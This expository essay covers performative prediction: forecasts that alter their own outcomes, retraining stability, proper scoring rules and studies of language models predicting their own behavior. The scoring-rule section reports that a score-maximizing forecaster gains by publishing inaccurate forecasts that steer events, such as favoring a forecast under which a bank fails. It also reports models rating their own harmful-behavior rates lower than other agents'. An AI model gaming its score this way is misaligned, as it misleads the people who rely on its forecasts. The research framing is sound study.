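Suppose an app publishes the probability each morning that a bridge will jam. If the figure is above 50%, drivers take another route and the bridge stays clear. Otherwise, they use the bridge and it jams. The drivers act like the contrary machine, but the app has no reflective oracle to consult. Like most real forecasters, it publishes a single number, has no guarantee that a consistent number exists, and has limited computing power. Drivers may also use rival apps that don't share its forecasts.

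### One number for everyone

The app is wrong whatever number it publishes, just like an oracle that reports exact probabilities. To imitate a reflective oracle, the app would have to answer only whether the probability of a jam is above 50%, and answer yes on a random half of mornings.

A driver with a plane to catch might want to avoid the bridge even at 10%. A reflective oracle can answer that driver's question separately, but a single published number has to work for drivers with every threshold, and everyone whose behavior it describes can see it.

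A language model normally samples its words from a probability distribution, so its answers are random. But its training doesn't set the odds at the value that would make its answers consistent. If a model answered yes on 70% of mornings, the bridge would jam on only 30%. At that rate, a reflective oracle would have to answer no every time.

### When people react gradually

Real drivers don't all change their minds at exactly 50%. Suppose they switch routes gradually as the forecast p rises from ½ − d to ½ + d, so that within this range the probability of a jam is

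f(p) = ½ − (p − ½)/(2d).

The bridge always jams below the range and never jams above it. The same equation describes the contrary machine when it queries the slightly imprecise oracle from earlier. Since f is continuous, an accurate forecast exists by Brouwer's theorem, and it is ½ for every positive d.

The app might look for this forecast by publishing a number, observing how often the bridge jams, and publishing that frequency next. Near ½, each round multiplies the forecast's difference from ½ by the slope of f, which is −1/(2d), so the forecast moves further from ½ if d is below ½. With d = 0.1, a forecast of 0.51 is only one percentage point from the accurate one, but it leads to 0.45, then 0.75, and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, with each forecast as wrong as possible.

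Repeated correction converges only if d is above ½, that is, only if even a forecast of 0 or 1 leaves some doubt about the outcome. With d = 1, successive corrections change a forecast of 0.9 to 0.3, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.525. So even if an accurate forecast exists, retraining may not reach it.

Smaller corrections help. If the app moves its prediction only a fraction η of the way toward the observed frequency, each round multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1 − η(1 + 1/(2d)). With d = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.4, so 0.51 leads to 0.504 and then 0.5016. But for the predictions to converge, η has to be below ⅓ when d is 0.1, and below about 0.004 when d is 0.001. The size of correction that works therefore depends on how sharply drivers react, which the app's designers may not know.

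A traffic app may not be able to learn from old traffic records how drivers will respond to its forecasts. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes experiments in which the mere presence of a supposed AI prediction could lead people to give up a guaranteed reward, although no algorithm had predicted anything. If drivers respond to the existence of a forecast as well as to what it predicts, their behavior before the app launched is a poor guide to their behavior afterward.

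### Retraining on the results

Economists and sociologists discussed forecasts that change their own outcomes long before machine learning researchers did. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its standard form in machine learning. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that would result from that model's use.

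These goals can conflict with accuracy and with each other. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an example from the 2020 paper with the same structure as the bridge with a sharp threshold. No single forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Under squared-error loss, the optimal forecast is ½, although it makes a jam certain and so has a loss of ¼.

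Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the data react weakly enough. The condition is that

ρ = Lβ/γ < 1,

where L limits how far the data shift when the model changes, β limits how much a shift in the data changes the gradient of the loss, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. For the squared error of a single probability, β and γ are both 2, so ρ is the steepest slope of f, ignoring its sign. For the gradual version of the bridge, ρ is 1/(2d), and the condition is again that d must be above ½.

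The condition is easier to meet if some of the data are unaffected by the forecast. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if that share is α, ρ can be as high as 1/(1 − α). With d = 0.25, ρ is 2 and ordinary retraining fails. If 60% of the data came from mornings when nobody saw the forecast, the limit on ρ would be 2.5 and retraining would converge.

When ρ is above 1, a stable model may exist but be very hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that even when ρ is only slightly above 1, finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. A reflective oracle has to solve the same kind of problem, since its answers to the players' queries form an equilibrium. The hardness result describes the worst case for models with many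 parameters. When there is only one probability to predict and the reaction to it is continuous, as in the gradual version of the bridge, the app could find the accurate forecast by binary search, given enough mornings.

Many real reactions to predictions are not continuous. Farina and Perdomo give the example of public schools that intervene when a student's predicted probability of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, with students below it more likely to graduate than those above it.

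Farina and Perdomo solve the problem by randomizing, as a reflective oracle does. They use a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss approaches or beats that of the best single model in hindsight, no matter how the data arise. The forecaster saves every model the algorithm produces and picks one at random for each prediction. The resulting mixture is approximately stable no matter how people react, meaning that no single model would have done much better on the data the mixture produces.

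For the bridge, one such mixture publishes 0.499 on half of mornings and 0.501 on the other half, so the bridge jams half the time. The average squared error is about 0.251, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of ½ on the same data. Anyone who sees 0.501 knows the bridge will stay clear, just as anyone who sees the oracle's answer to the contrary machine knows what the machine will output. In both cases, the probability of ½ is correct only before the random choice is made.

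Common learning methods can produce such a mixture. If the app starts with a forecast of 0 and then publishes the average of all past outcomes each time, its forecasts are 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on, approaching ½. Each new outcome changes the average less, so the corrections shrink automatically. The reflective predictor, which is calibrated on every sequence, also approaches ½ when each outcome contradicts its forecast.

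These methods have to deploy a model to see how people react to it, and large companies may be able to release only a few dozen models a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, show how to find a mixture within ε of stability in roughly k log(1/ε) deployments, where k is the number of parameters. With earlier methods, the number of deployments grew as a power of 1/ε. They also prove that for small ε, no method can do much better in the worst case. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the mixture's model parameters gives a single model that is also approximately stable.

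### What a scoring rule rewards

A forecaster that tries to maximize its score may not look for an accurate forecast. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast after the outcome is known, and it is strictly proper if an honest forecast always has a higher expected score than any other. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on these rules assumes the forecast does not affect the outcome, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

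Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens without this assumption. For example, suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a concert will sell out, and a high forecast attracts buyers. If the newspaper publishes p, the true probability is 0.8 + 0.25(p − 0.8), so the only accurate forecast is 0.8. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a forecast of p for an event with true probability q has an expected score of

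4pq − 2q − 2p² + 1.

Substituting the true probability for q gives an expected score of 1.9p − p² − 0.2, which is highest at p = 0.95. The concert then sells out with probability 0.8375. The newspaper's forecast is about 11 percentage points too high, but its expected score is 0.7025, compared with 0.68 for the accurate forecast. The inaccuracy lowers the score, but making the outcome easier to predict raises it by more.

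Oesterheld and colleagues give limits on this kind of inaccuracy. Let L be the steepest slope of the true probability as a function of the forecast. With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the best-scoring forecast p satisfies

distance from the true probability ≤ L · |p − ½|,

and if L is below 1,

distance from the accurate forecast ≤ L/(1 − L) · |p − ½|.

For the concert, the limits are 0.1125 and 0.15, and the newspaper's forecast reaches both. Other smooth scoring rules have a similar limit, L · s/c, where s is the steepness and c the minimum curvature of an accurate forecast's expected score, as a function of that forecast.

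The concert example is typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if we draw the reaction at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

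With two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as we like, but such a rule is impractical. If L is 0.25 and we allow an error of 0.01, the rule penalizes a small misreport about 19 times as heavily near ⅔ as near ½. If we allow an error of only 0.001, the ratio is about six trillion. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

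The same quadratic rule leads to accurate forecasts if the forecaster treats the outcome as given. Once the newspaper sees that the true probability is 0.8375, it can work out that a forecast of 0.8375 would have scored best against that probability. Publishing 0.8375 changes the true probability to about 0.809, and publishing 0.809 changes it to about 0.802, so the forecasts approach 0.8. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, retraining, gradient descent and no-regret learning can all lead to accurate forecasts in this way.

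A language model's initial training also treats outcomes as given, because the text it learns to predict already exists. The training therefore doesn't reward the model for influencing events, but the model also gets no practice in accounting for its own influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes two ways a model could still come to choose forecasts for their effects. It might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, either by design or because it learned to. Or it might learn from historical data in a way that generalizes badly when its forecasts begin to affect events. Later training that rewards a model for its score on events its forecasts have influenced would directly encourage the newspaper's kind of exaggeration.

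Even a forecaster that could give only accurate forecasts would have a reason to prefer some over others. In the earlier bank example, the consistent failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.95 have expected quadratic scores of 0.82, 0.52 and 0.905, so the forecaster scores highest with the forecast of 0.95, under which the bank will probably fail.

### What language models can predict about themselves

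A reflective oracle can give a program its own output probabilities without running the program. Resource-limited oracles and logical inductors need less computation but are still far from practical. A language model has to estimate its own behavior. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) gives the example of asking a model how it would respond to a user called Eliza. The model may answer as if Eliza had just greeted it, or predict a reply quite different from the one it would give. An AI agent that can send prompts to a copy of itself could check the copy's reply instead. But if every copy did the same before answering, the simulations would never end.

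Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured self-prediction in twelve model configurations from six labs, using nine behavioral evaluations. In one evaluation, they recorded how often each model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, across a range of academic subjects. They compared several ways of predicting these rates by how well the predictions correlated with the actual rates. A correlation of 1 means the two rose and fell exactly together, and 0 means they had no relationship.

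| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
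| Other models' predictions about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behavior | 0.53 |

The models' predictions reflected some information about how AI systems behave, but very little that was specific to the model making them. Given the exact questions, the models made predictions that fit their own behavior only 0.02 better than they fit other models' behavior. Asking a model about itself did introduce a bias. Given only a description, models predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

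The three frontier models in the study were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their correlations for direct self-reports were 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. The study therefore found no clear improvement with scale, though a modest one is possible.

Blandfort and Pawar also finetuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at the kind of self-prediction they were trained on, but the training also changed their behavior, so their new predictions partly described the models as they were before finetuning. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. If a model learns to predict a rate of 30% but the training moves the actual rate to 40%, the prediction is wrong. Training the model again on the new rate might bring the predicted and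 actual rates closer together or push them further apart, depending on how strongly its behavior responds to the training, as with the app's forecasts.

Other experiments have found more self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes several. In one, Binder and colleagues finetuned models to predict their own responses in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than other models finetuned to predict the same responses. A later study attributed this kind of advantage to similarity, since models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself.

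*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which finetuning gave models randomly chosen priorities. The models' reports of how much weight they gave each consideration correlated with the weights that drove their choices (0.54 and 0.50). Models without the finetuning couldn't guess the weights (0.10 and −0.01). However, the finetuned models may have learned a fact about their preferences without being able to observe how they make a decision.

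Asking a model to think harder about itself may not help it predict its own answers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), researchers asked models to find the smallest change to an input that would change their own answer. Telling the models to imagine their response to each altered input barely changed the overall results, and the imagined responses were often wrong.

In all of these experiments, the model made its prediction separately from the behavior it was predicting. The same is true in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), where models predict the first, second or third word of an answer they have yet to write, or the conclusion they would reach after reasoning about a moral dilemma. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), models estimate the probability that a change to a prompt will change their answer. These are useful tests of self-knowledge, but a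 reflective oracle is needed only when the prediction affects the behavior. A direct test would show a model its own forecast of what it will do, then check whether any forecast is still correct after the model has seen it.

Even in the finance study *Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026), the models' predictions couldn't affect the outcomes. Park told three frontier models that forecasts help to shape markets, but asked them to forecast episodes that had already happened, such as the dot-com bubble.

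Models may also reason badly about self-reference. Two sentences that each assert the other's truth are circular but consistent, since both can be true. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) finds that language models tend to treat this kind of unresolved circularity as a contradiction. A model with this habit might conclude that no consistent forecast exists when there are several.

### Whether forecasters share an oracle

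Wyeth and colleagues find it reasonable for people to model others as having roughly the same computing power as themselves. Since that power is limited, people's reasoning about one another has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. But the researchers doubt that separate players would consult the same oracle, and find that assumption more sensible within a single agent. More speculatively, they suggest that a shared oracle might also be a reasonable assumption for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

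Copies of one language model, an example of the similar agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, are another candidate. If we give two copies the same question and sample independently, each answer is drawn separately from the same probabilities, as it would be with a shared oracle. If we always pick the most likely word instead, their answers will normally be identical, and the copy that wins on a match would win Matching Pennies every time.

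Copies still lack the most important property of a shared oracle, which is giving correct answers about the agents that use it. Blandfort and Pawar's correlations suggest that models make similar but rather inaccurate predictions about how AI systems behave. Two copies could make identical predictions about what each will do and both be wrong.

Different AI systems can also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlated errors in the forecasts of three systems, and examines whether these errors had spread to Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Changes in the community's forecasts correlated at 0.20 with the direction of the AI predictions, but this correlation disappeared after the analysis controlled for the tendency of both to move toward the truth. Metaculus users are unusually skilled, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with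 0.161 for the best AI system, so they may have had little reason to copy it. Less skilled users might rely on AI forecasts more.

Forecasters can reach a kind of stability without sharing anything. Farina and Perdomo extend their first result to several learners whose forecasts jointly affect the data, such as competing navigation apps. If every app uses a no-regret algorithm, each app's average loss will be close to that of the best fixed model for the data it received. But the forecasts may become correlated as the apps react to the same traffic. The outcome is therefore closer to a correlated equilibrium than to the Nash equilibrium that a shared oracle produces through independent answers.
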